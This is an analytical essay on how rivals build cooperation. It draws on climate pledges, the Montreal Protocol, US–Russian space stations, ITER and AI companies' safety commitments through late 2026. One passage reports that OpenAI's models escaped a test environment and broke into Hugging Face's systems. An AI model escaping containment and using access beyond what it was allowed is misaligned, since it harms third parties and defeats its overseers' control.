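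|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a ratchet | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| With a ratchet | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.125 |

In this example, the ratchet raises the second pledge if costs double, but it lowers the first pledge by more than the average increase in the second. With other numbers, the total might rise. A government also has a tactical reason to pledge less at first, because that makes it easier to announce an increase five years later.

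The economists Carlo Gallier and Bodo Sturm tested such a rule in *The ratchet effect in social dilemmas* (2021). In their public goods experiment, some participants could not reduce their contributions from one round to the next. These participants contributed less at first, as the example suggests.

A ratchet also protects each partner from losing what the other has already given, as in Lockwood and Thomas's model, so it is most useful when it binds both sides. The Paris ratchet offers little of this protection because a government can leave the agreement or submit a weak pledge without penalty. Some governments can ignore the rule, while those that take it seriously have a reason to pledge cautiously.

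### What experiments suggest about review and reciprocity

Advocates of pledge and review hope that governments will promise more, and do more, if others examine their promises. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Groups chose a collective target, each member pledged an amount, and then each decided how much to contribute. In some groups, members also reviewed one another's efforts but could not punish anyone. Review led members to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had little effect on what they contributed.

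This result suggests that scrutiny of any promises exchanged between AI rivals, including the safety policies that companies set for themselves, may improve the announcements more than the behavior. But the students in the laboratory did not face the voters, courts and journalists who can hold a real government to its word.

A common commitment may work better than individual pledges. Suppose that each unit of emissions cuts costs the country making it 1 and gives each of five countries a benefit of 0.4. A country that promises one more unit by itself loses 0.6. If all five agree to match the lowest offer, raising that offer by one unit gives each country a net gain of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. A selfish government would then want a high common level, and it risks nothing by proposing one, because no country has to do more than the lowest offer.

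Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested this idea in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). Participants negotiated contributions to a public good that benefited some of them more than others, and they could choose whether to take part and whether to commit. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as in Paris, others negotiated one uniform commitment, and others negotiated a common agreement with a different obligation for each member. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not the experimenters enforced agreements, but it also gained the most from enforcement.

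Both experiments assume that players care what others do. To find out whether the public does, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz used surveys in the United States and 25 other countries for *Conditional cooperation and climate change* (2014). They found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to support other responses, such as economic sanctions or shaming in international forums, especially against polluters that had violated a treaty.

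These attitudes fit the mild response to the American withdrawals. They also make retaliation in kind less credible, because a government that polluted more in response to a rival's pollution might get little support at home. The public may react differently to an AI race. More pollution would protect nobody, but a government that resumed racing could say it was protecting its people from a dangerous rival.

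### The dispute over shallow promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned what a good record of compliance proves. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States may keep a shallow agreement because it requires little of them. A deeper agreement creates more temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement, as in the repeated game described earlier.

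The latest pledges provide some support for this argument. In a thread about UNEP's report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj observed that countries on track to meet their pledges typically have targets much weaker than current trends (Rogelj (2026) adds that many others still need stronger policies). Russia and Turkey submitted new pledges that appear less ambitious than their existing policies, according to Nation Thailand. A country with such a pledge can comply perfectly without giving anything up. Under Andrew Kydd's theory of costly signals, a rival would learn almost nothing from that compliance.

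Shortly before the Paris conference, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed an alternative in *Price carbon* (2015). They argued that individual pledges encourage free riding and that countries should negotiate a common price on carbon emissions under the principle "I will if you will." Payments to poorer countries would help persuade them to join. The proposal broadly resembles the conditional contribution mechanisms tested at Heidelberg, but it relies on a single price that everyone can compare.

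Defenders of the Paris approach answer that governments would not have accepted anything stricter. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialized countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer argued in *Paris: Beyond the Climate Dead End through Pledge and Review?* (2016) that the Paris negotiations succeeded only because the obligations were vague and governments kept wide discretion. They thought the agreement's success would depend on whether groups within each country could use it to put pressure on their own governments.

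The early evidence supported both sides, since nearly every country joined but the first pledges were weak. The 2035 round was a better test, because starting with weak pledges makes sense only if they later become stronger, and so far they barely have. Keohane and Oppenheimer may still be right that no stricter agreement was possible in 2015, but the hope that repeated rounds would steadily raise the pledges looks much weaker than it did then.

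The argument for shallow entry is also less persuasive for frontier AI. A climate agreement needs wide participation because emissions come from every country. Far fewer companies and states can build the most capable AI systems, so they have less reason to accept weak terms to attract many members. They would still have to get the most reluctant leading developers to join.

### How the Montreal Protocol got stricter

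Gradual tightening has worked much better for the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that promoted research but required no cuts in CFCs. They then adopted the Montreal Protocol and repeatedly made it stricter.

| Year | What governments agreed |
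|---|---|
| 1987 | Industrialized countries would halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | They would end it by 2000, and a new fund would help developing countries |
| 1992 | They would end it by 1996 |
| 2016 | Countries would gradually reduce hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Developing countries had later deadlines. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

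Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority of the parties can adopt a stricter schedule for chemicals the protocol already covers, and that schedule binds every party without another round of ratification. A government that votes for a faster phase-out therefore knows that its competitors will face the stricter schedule too, whereas a government that raises its pledge under the Paris Agreement binds only itself.

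Trade measures gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from nonmembers, and later exports to them as well. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that staying out costs it 1 for each member that restricts trade with it. The country does better to stay out if there are three members and to join if there are five. Once enough countries have joined, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The protocol also could not take effect until at least 11 parties, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so a few early members would not be left on their own.

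The fund established in 1990 paid developing countries' additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Substitutes also made the switch easier for industry, because CFC producers could sell them. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Fossil fuels are a much larger part of the economy, and no single substitute could replace them as easily.

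These features worked together, so it is hard to know which mattered most. They all changed what a country gained by cooperating or lost by staying out, and the Paris pledges do this much less. A path to pooled AI development would probably need similar incentives, such as access to shared computing power for members. Substitutes are harder to imagine, because a company that stops training more capable models can keep selling its existing ones but has no equivalent product to replace the models it chose not to train.

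The Montreal Protocol also had to deal with cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced a large share of the increase to eastern China. Detection took more than five years, even though an international network was constantly measuring the atmosphere. China then stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The delay did not ruin the agreement, because a few factories making cheap foam insulation could not give their country a lasting advantage over others.

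## From Apollo–Soyuz to a shared space station

Among cases in which rivals took small steps, the International Space Station comes closest to pooled development. The United States and Russia had to build it together, whereas the Montreal Protocol required rivals to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals. The two countries put the station's first modules into orbit in 1998, 36 years after the first US–Soviet agreement on space, and they still run it jointly.

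### From weather data to a docking in orbit

In February 1962, after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the earth, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting closer cooperation in space. That year NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange weather data from satellites, coordinate measurements of the earth's magnetic field and experiment with satellite communications. They set up a permanent link between Washington and Moscow, known as the "cold line," to carry the weather data.

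The results were disappointing, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a study written for Congress in the 1980s. The Soviet weather data arrived late and were worse than the Americans had expected. A joint study of space biology did not appear until 1975. In September 1963, Kennedy proposed a much larger step, a joint flight to the moon, but he died two months later. The Johnson administration went back to small "first steps" that it hoped to broaden, and the Soviet government rejected or ignored most of them. Both countries were still racing to the moon, so neither had much reason to show the other its engineering.

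The United States won that race in July 1969, and engineers from the two countries began discussing a common docking system the following year. American diplomats and intelligence officials warned the first NASA delegation to Moscow that the Soviets would talk endlessly and then "break our hearts," according to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed that an American Apollo spacecraft would dock with a Soviet Soyuz. The official purpose was to show that one country could rescue the other's crew, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

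Earlier docking systems had two different halves, one fitting into the other. The engineers instead chose an "androgynous" design with the same kind of port on both spacecraft, as Hackaday's *The Apollo-Soyuz Legacy Lives On, Fifty Years Later* (2025) explains. Each side built its own version, and the two had to match only where they touched. The Soviet team brought a two-fifths scale model and documents in both languages, and both sides signed the test plan. Hardware tests took 14 weeks in 1973 and two months in 1974.

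The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked on July 17, 1975, and stayed together for nearly two days while the crews carried out five joint experiments. The mission cost the United States about $250 million. The project was safe for both governments because each had to reveal how its docking port worked but not how to build its rockets. Either could also have withdrawn before launch and kept a working spacecraft.

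### Seventeen years without a next step

Apollo–Soyuz was supposed to lead to larger joint projects. In May 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study flights of the American space shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station, and perhaps an international station later. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, note that roughly this happened two decades later. But the Carter administration did not carry out the plan, because of Soviet human rights violations and then the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan. After the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration let the whole space agreement lapse.

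France faced the same events but never ended its joint work with the Soviet Union. It reduced or expanded that work as relations changed, and a French astronaut flew to a Soviet station in 1982. Washington could therefore have kept some cooperation going, but it chose not to, even though American and Soviet engineers had spent about five years working together on Apollo–Soyuz.

A new agreement in 1987, during the thaw that came with Gorbachev's arms initiatives, listed 16 areas for cooperation but left out human spaceflight. In 1991 the two governments agreed to exchange one astronaut for one cosmonaut. The Soviets had also wanted the shuttle to dock with their Mir space station, but the Americans refused, reportedly because officials worried about technology transfer and national security. The Americans agreed to a docking in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

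### How Russia joined the station

By 1993 both countries' plans for a new station were in trouble. The American project, Space Station Freedom, had become so expensive that President Clinton's budget director wanted to cancel it, and in June it survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. Russia planned a successor to Mir but could not afford it. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, Russia's main builder of crewed spacecraft, suggested that combining the two projects could save billions of dollars.

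One obstacle was a Russian contract to sell rocket engines to India, along with the technology to make more. The United States said this violated an international arrangement restricting exports of missile technology. It threatened sanctions on more Russian organizations, but also offered Russia a role in the station and access to the market for launching commercial satellites. On July 15, 1993, Russia canceled the technology transfer but still delivered the engines. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role. This was a fast, conditional exchange between governments that each had something the other wanted, very different from Osgood's patient unilateral initiatives.

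In September the two governments agreed on three phases. American shuttles would first fly to Mir, then the countries would operate a Russian and an American module together, and finally they would complete a permanent station with Europe, Japan and Canada. In December Russia accepted a formal invitation to join. NASA promised to pay Russia $400 million over four years for its services. Including other purchases, American payments to Russia came to nearly $650 million for fiscal years 1994 to 1997, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised Congress.

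The flights to Mir let each side test the other before depending on it. If Russia had failed to deliver, NASA would have lost money and some research, but it would still have had its shuttles. Shuttles docked with Mir nine times between 1995 and 1998, and seven Americans lived there. In 1997 a fire broke out on the station, and a cargo ship later collided with it. Some members of Congress wanted to bring the Americans home, but NASA continued the program.

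### A station that neither side could run alone

The final phase was riskier because Russian equipment was now essential. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, the same office's report, warned that putting Russian parts on the project's "critical path" created unprecedented risks. The partners divided the work so that each supplied things the other needed.

| Need | Original provider | Providers in 2026 |
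|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Mostly the United States | Mostly the United States |
| Raising the orbit, which air resistance slowly lowers | Mainly Russia | Russia, with some help from American cargo ships |
| Refueling the station's thrusters | Russia | Russia |
| Carrying crews | Both | Both, after nine years in which only Russia could |
| Emergency return to earth | Russia | Both |

This division changes the payoffs in the repeated game described earlier. A partner that left would take only a few modules, which would soon run short of power or fall out of orbit. Its rewards for leaving, *d* at first and *w* later, would both be smaller than *a*, the reward for cooperating, so each side would want to stay as long as it expected the other to.

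The partners also limited what they had to share. The United States paid for Zarya, the first module, but Russian engineers built it, so NASA acquired the module without learning everything about how to build it. Under the 1998 agreement on the station, each partner keeps legal control of its own modules. The partners exchange the technical data they need to connect and operate the station, but no partner has to break its own export laws. A joint AI project would therefore involve more sharing than the station does if the partners shared their training methods and model weights.

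Dependence caused problems when one side was late. Russia launched its service module, which provided living quarters and propulsion, in July 2000, about two years behind schedule. Until then, Zarya circled the earth with no crew. James Oberg, an American space writer who blamed NASA for launching too early, wrote that two of Zarya's six batteries had failed after one year. NASA also paid for a backup propulsion module, which it never had to use.

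### Did the early steps make the station possible?

Apollo–Soyuz does not seem to have created lasting trust, because cooperation neither survived the next crisis nor resumed easily afterwards. The American and Soviet governments let their agreement lapse in 1982, left human spaceflight out of its replacement, and could not agree on a docking with Mir in 1991. American policy changed only when the Soviet Union collapsed.

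The reasons American officials gave at the time also had little to do with trust. Intelligence estimates suggested that unpaid Russian engineers might sell their skills to hostile governments, so Washington wanted to give them civilian work. It also wanted to support President Yeltsin and discourage missile exports. Russia needed the money. In 1994 its space agency received about a quarter of the funding it had asked for, and its space industry had lost around a third of its workers in three years. NASA needed votes in Congress. A year after the station survived by one vote, it won in the House by more than 100 votes with Russia as a partner.

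Some of these fears may have been exaggerated. In 2000, Logsdon and Millar collected the views of ten specialists on Russia and security for a NASA-funded assessment. One thought Russian officials had encouraged much of the alarm about emigrating engineers to get Western money. Most saw real effects within the Russian space industry, which had moved from military to civilian control and become more careful about exports. They saw much less effect on relations between the two countries, and one said that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal."

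The early steps did prove useful later, though. The shuttle docked with Mir using a later version of the androgynous port, and the same family of ports joins the American and Russian parts of the station today. The idea of flying the shuttle to a Russian station was also 15 years old by the time politicians were ready for it. Engineers had already worked out part of the solution, which probably saved time in the 1990s, but it took the end of the Cold War for anyone to use it.

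The case that Shuttle–Mir built trust is stronger, since the program came immediately before the larger commitment and tested the same people and equipment. However, the governments had agreed on all three phases before the first docking, so the flights helped them carry out the decision to share a station but did not lead them to it.

### Crimea, Ukraine and the air leaks

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because the shuttle had retired in 2011 and only Soyuz could carry astronauts to the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, mocked this dependence by suggesting that the Americans use a trampoline. By the time SpaceX began flying crews in 2020, NASA had spent about $4 billion on roughly 70 Soyuz seats.

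Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of the partnership. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In July, his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Yet that same month, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

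Other joint space projects did not survive. The European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that was due to launch in September 2022. Europe could delay the rover and replace the Russian parts, but nobody could quickly replace either half of the station, and people were living in it. This comparison is good evidence that mutual dependence rather than goodwill held the station partnership together.

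Dependence doesn't prevent disputes. In June 2026 NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation as air leaks worsened, while the two sides disagreed about how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). A month later Roscosmos announced that both countries would operate the station through 2030. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) adds that they discussed common technical standards for their separate future stations.

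NASA's *Expedition 75 Welcomes Crew-13 and Preps for Crew-12 Departure* (2026) reports that the Russian cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov took command of the space station from the American astronaut Jessica Meir on October 4, 2026, with 11 people aboard. Later that month, Roscosmos said that the exchange of seats would continue until 2030. Anadolu Agency's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* ("Russia and the US extend their exchange of flights to the ISS to 2030", 2026) reported that a Russian deputy prime minister said his government was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners.

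### The rival that Congress kept out

China has never been a partner in the station. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special permission. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it, objected to the Chinese government's human rights record and feared that China would steal American technology. Congress has renewed the restriction repeatedly.

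The amendment did not stop China, which had already approved a space station in 2010, from completing Tiangong in 2022. American rules also could not control what Russia passed on to China. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists described China's Shenzhou spacecraft as "clearly an upgrade" of Soyuz and thought other transfers might have gone unnoticed. A partner in a joint AI project could pass its methods to an outsider in the same way.

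The United States agreed to share a space station with Russia in 1993, when Russia was a weakened rival with decades of space station experience that NASA lacked. By 2011 it had shut out China, a rising rival that had flown only three crewed missions. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt that the United States will pool frontier AI with China, which is still a rising rival.

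### The fusion project that keeps running late

Countries have pooled advanced technology in another way at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. In 2006 it signed the final agreement with the European Union, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. All seven are still members, and Russia delivered a large magnet after invading Ukraine.

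The members mostly contribute parts instead of money, and several of them often make the same kind of part so that each learns how. Europe and South Korea, for instance, both built sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. This shares the knowledge fairly but makes the parts harder to fit together. Engineers had to repair cracked cooling pipes and sections of the vessel whose edges did not match.

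In 2006 the ITER partners expected to start their fusion reactor in 2016, at a cost of about €5 billion. The schedule announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034, and that revision alone added about €5 billion more. The delay has not broken up the partnership, partly because no member expected fusion to give a rival a sudden advantage. A joint AI project that fell even two years behind would give its members a strong reason to leave and compete.

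### Why a space station is easier to share

By the time Russia joined, the contest for prestige in space was over. A partner that learned everything about the station could not use that knowledge to disarm the others. The parts were also physical, so Russia could not copy the American solar panels and leave. But an AI developer that left with a copy of the shared model weights would still have a working system, so its *w* might equal or exceed *a*. Joint control of something that partners cannot copy, such as a data center, would resemble the station more closely.

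Cooperating on the station also didn't threaten any company's business, because governments paid for it and did not expect a profit. But American and Russian companies competed for the same satellite launch customers. In September 1993, in the same set of agreements that brought Russia toward the station, the United States protected Russia's competitors by limiting Russia to eight commercial launches through 2000.

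## What AI companies promised each other before September 2026

The space station's partners stayed together because neither could run it alone. AI companies do not depend on each other in this way, and most of their promises before September 2026 were modest: to share warnings, publish safety policies and, in one case, test each other's models. The first promise was more ambitious, with OpenAI pledging in 2018 to stop competing and help a rival under certain conditions.

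### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The company worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The Charter therefore commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

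The clause resembles Samejima's proposal that partners promise the last step of a project in advance. But OpenAI did not specify what help it would give, or whether it would get any control over the project. Its staff might end up working for the winner, which would not be pooled development. No leading rival is known to have made a similar promise in return.

The trigger is also hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's values and estimate its chance of success without seeing its unreleased work, then admit that it was behind when its own investors had the most to lose. In a close race, the condition might never be met. If three companies each had an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%, but none would have a "better-than-even" chance. The clause fits a rival with a clear lead much better, but that rival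 would need OpenAI's help least.

OpenAI referred to the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), and the clause survived the company's restructuring two years later. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new for-profit corporation must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. It is less clear that the memorandum requires the company to keep the promise it must publish. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, welcomed the concession in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but pointed out that the clause is not in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to be legally binding.

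In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omitted the Charter's clause about stepping aside for a safer project. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. The omission doesn't establish that, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further." This is vaguer than the Charter's clause, but it doesn't require a rival to be ahead.

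In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare. The promise is still formally in place, but there is little public evidence that OpenAI has worked out how to carry it out.

### Promises to governments and warnings to rivals

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Nine more companies joined later. Each group made its promises together and to the government. A company therefore did not have to wait for a rival to respond, but it also could not answer a rival's broken promise by withdrawing its own restraint toward that rival.

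Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them got zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security but not disclosed it, since publishing the details could help thieves. Rivals could not tell from the public record which companies these were.

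In the same month as the first White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This was closer to a reciprocal commitment, because each company would both give and receive warnings. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether some members receive information but rarely share it.

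A company also can't pass on a warning about something it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and realized it only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

### Safety policies and an exchange of tests

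At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included Zhipu AI, from China. Four more companies joined later. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress just before the Paris summit, describing its internal safety advisory group and a board committee that oversees major releases.

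*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted 12 developers with published policies, and Zhipu was not among them. The policies also varied in quality. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that the leading companies' policies "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

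Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks its example moved the others. In March 2025 he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. This somewhat overstates Anthropic's influence and how quickly the others followed. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt a policy, in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Governments were also asking for policies by then. Still, this is the clearest case before September 2026 of one company taking a public step and its rivals answering with something comparable.

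In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results together in August. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

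OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models simultaneously and on comparable terms, and each accepted some embarrassment by letting a rival publish criticism. But they tested only models that were already on the market, and neither learned how the other trained them. The exchange also did not soften their commercial rivalry. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests. Rivals can evidently continue limited cooperation on safety during a dispute, much as NASA and its Russian partners kept working together on the space station after 2014.

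### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model did not depend on what other companies did. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their policies to take their rivals' behavior into account.

Anthropic was the first to warn that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The warning appeared in a footnote to the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024.

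OpenAI followed in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), announcing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It attached four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

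Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has milder wording. The company says some of its measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." This is an argument for industry-wide rules and doesn't by itself allow Google DeepMind to lower its safeguards, but it makes it easier for the company to decide later that acting alone is pointless.

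Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its first Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, which is a private version of pledge and review.

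Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

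The argument is reasonable if rivals would ignore a pause and if the company that paused had been making the others safer. But a company with so much revenue at stake is not a neutral judge of either condition. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the pledge before anyone had tested whether rivals would respond to a pause.

Later that year OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. It paused some training and testing after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, described new safeguards that would guide the company's pace. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later. The pause shows that competition doesn't rule out every unilateral delay, but OpenAI had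 its own security problems to fix, and a few weeks is much less than Anthropic's original pledge might have required.

### How a protective clause can spread a decline

A company that ties its safeguards to its rivals' avoids bearing the burden of safety alone. But this rule can lower everyone's safeguards even if nobody wants to cheat. Suppose two companies start with safeguards of strength 100, and in every round each matches what it thinks the other has. Each sees only part of the other's precautions and underestimates them by 10%.

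| Rule | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rival's apparent safeguards | 90 | 59 | 35 |
| Stay 5% above them | 95 | 75 | 57 |

A promise to remain more protective than the rival slows the decline, but stops it only if the margin is large enough to cover the error, which in this example means a margin of about 11%. OpenAI's promise to confirm a change before reacting to it addresses the problem more directly. Its promise to announce any adjustment would let outsiders object, but the announcement would also give the next company the evidence it needed to lower its own requirements. OpenAI did not promise to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals strengthened theirs.

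Minimum commitments that apply whatever rivals do would stop the decline. Anthropic's list of what it will do regardless of its rivals could provide them, although the company can revise it. Critics worry more about the example Anthropic has set. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. However, there is no good evidence that OpenAI's clause caused Anthropic's revision. Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's framework did not change between April 2025 and September 2026.

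California can now penalize a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to meet such requirements. Not For Private Gain complains that this document omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI says its older, broader framework remains the foundation of its approach. Still, a company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, just as the Paris Agreement's ratchet gives a cautious government a reason to pledge less.

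Anthropic's revision also includes a commitment that could work in the opposite direction: the company will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This commitment is conditional, like those in the Heidelberg experiment, but no computer selects the largest group whose conditions are met. If every developer adopted the same rule, they might all comply or all wait, and either outcome would be consistent with their promises.

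Anthropic recommends that developers protect advanced models from the strongest attackers, but adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That would remove one barrier to sharing between rivals, though they would still be far from giving each other the weights.

### The employees' request for a way to slow down

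By July 2026, many of the people who had helped write or defend these policies were asking for outside help. Kaplan was among the more than 1,000 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools to slow AI development. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed it.

The signatories addressed the US government rather than their own employers, and no company committed itself to anything. The statement is therefore weak as a costly signal, since even an executive who intended to keep racing could sign it with little sacrifice. Schulman signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that each company would know that people at the others thought so too. That knowledge could matter in a trust dilemma.

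The signatories differed in which rivalry they had in mind. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that avoiding catastrophe would take "much, much better coordination." Christian Ryan of Anthropic considered an American-backed effort essential to "the liberties of the free world." His view gives American companies a reason to cooperate with each other, but not obviously a reason to cooperate with China.

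The tools they requested would also help with the companies' existing promises. Anthropic's conditional commitments apply only when it is confident about what other developers are doing, and the companies had no agreed way to check each other's unreleased models.

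## The exchange of steps among AI companies from September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic offered to let outsiders examine its work from within the company, and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI answered with a narrower program in November, and Anthropic then took a further step. This exchange is the closest AI companies have come to Osgood's GRIT.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Answer or shortfall |
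|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators and proposes two further steps for the industry | OpenAI's chief executive promises the same; the heads of SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorse the direction |
| September 29 | Companies sign the White House Accord | The promise of outside "auditors or evaluators" is looser than Anthropic's |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR has employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
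| November 5 | METR publishes its findings on Anthropic | Anthropic has removed most of the key evidence |
| November 16 | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors | Their access is limited to particular questions |
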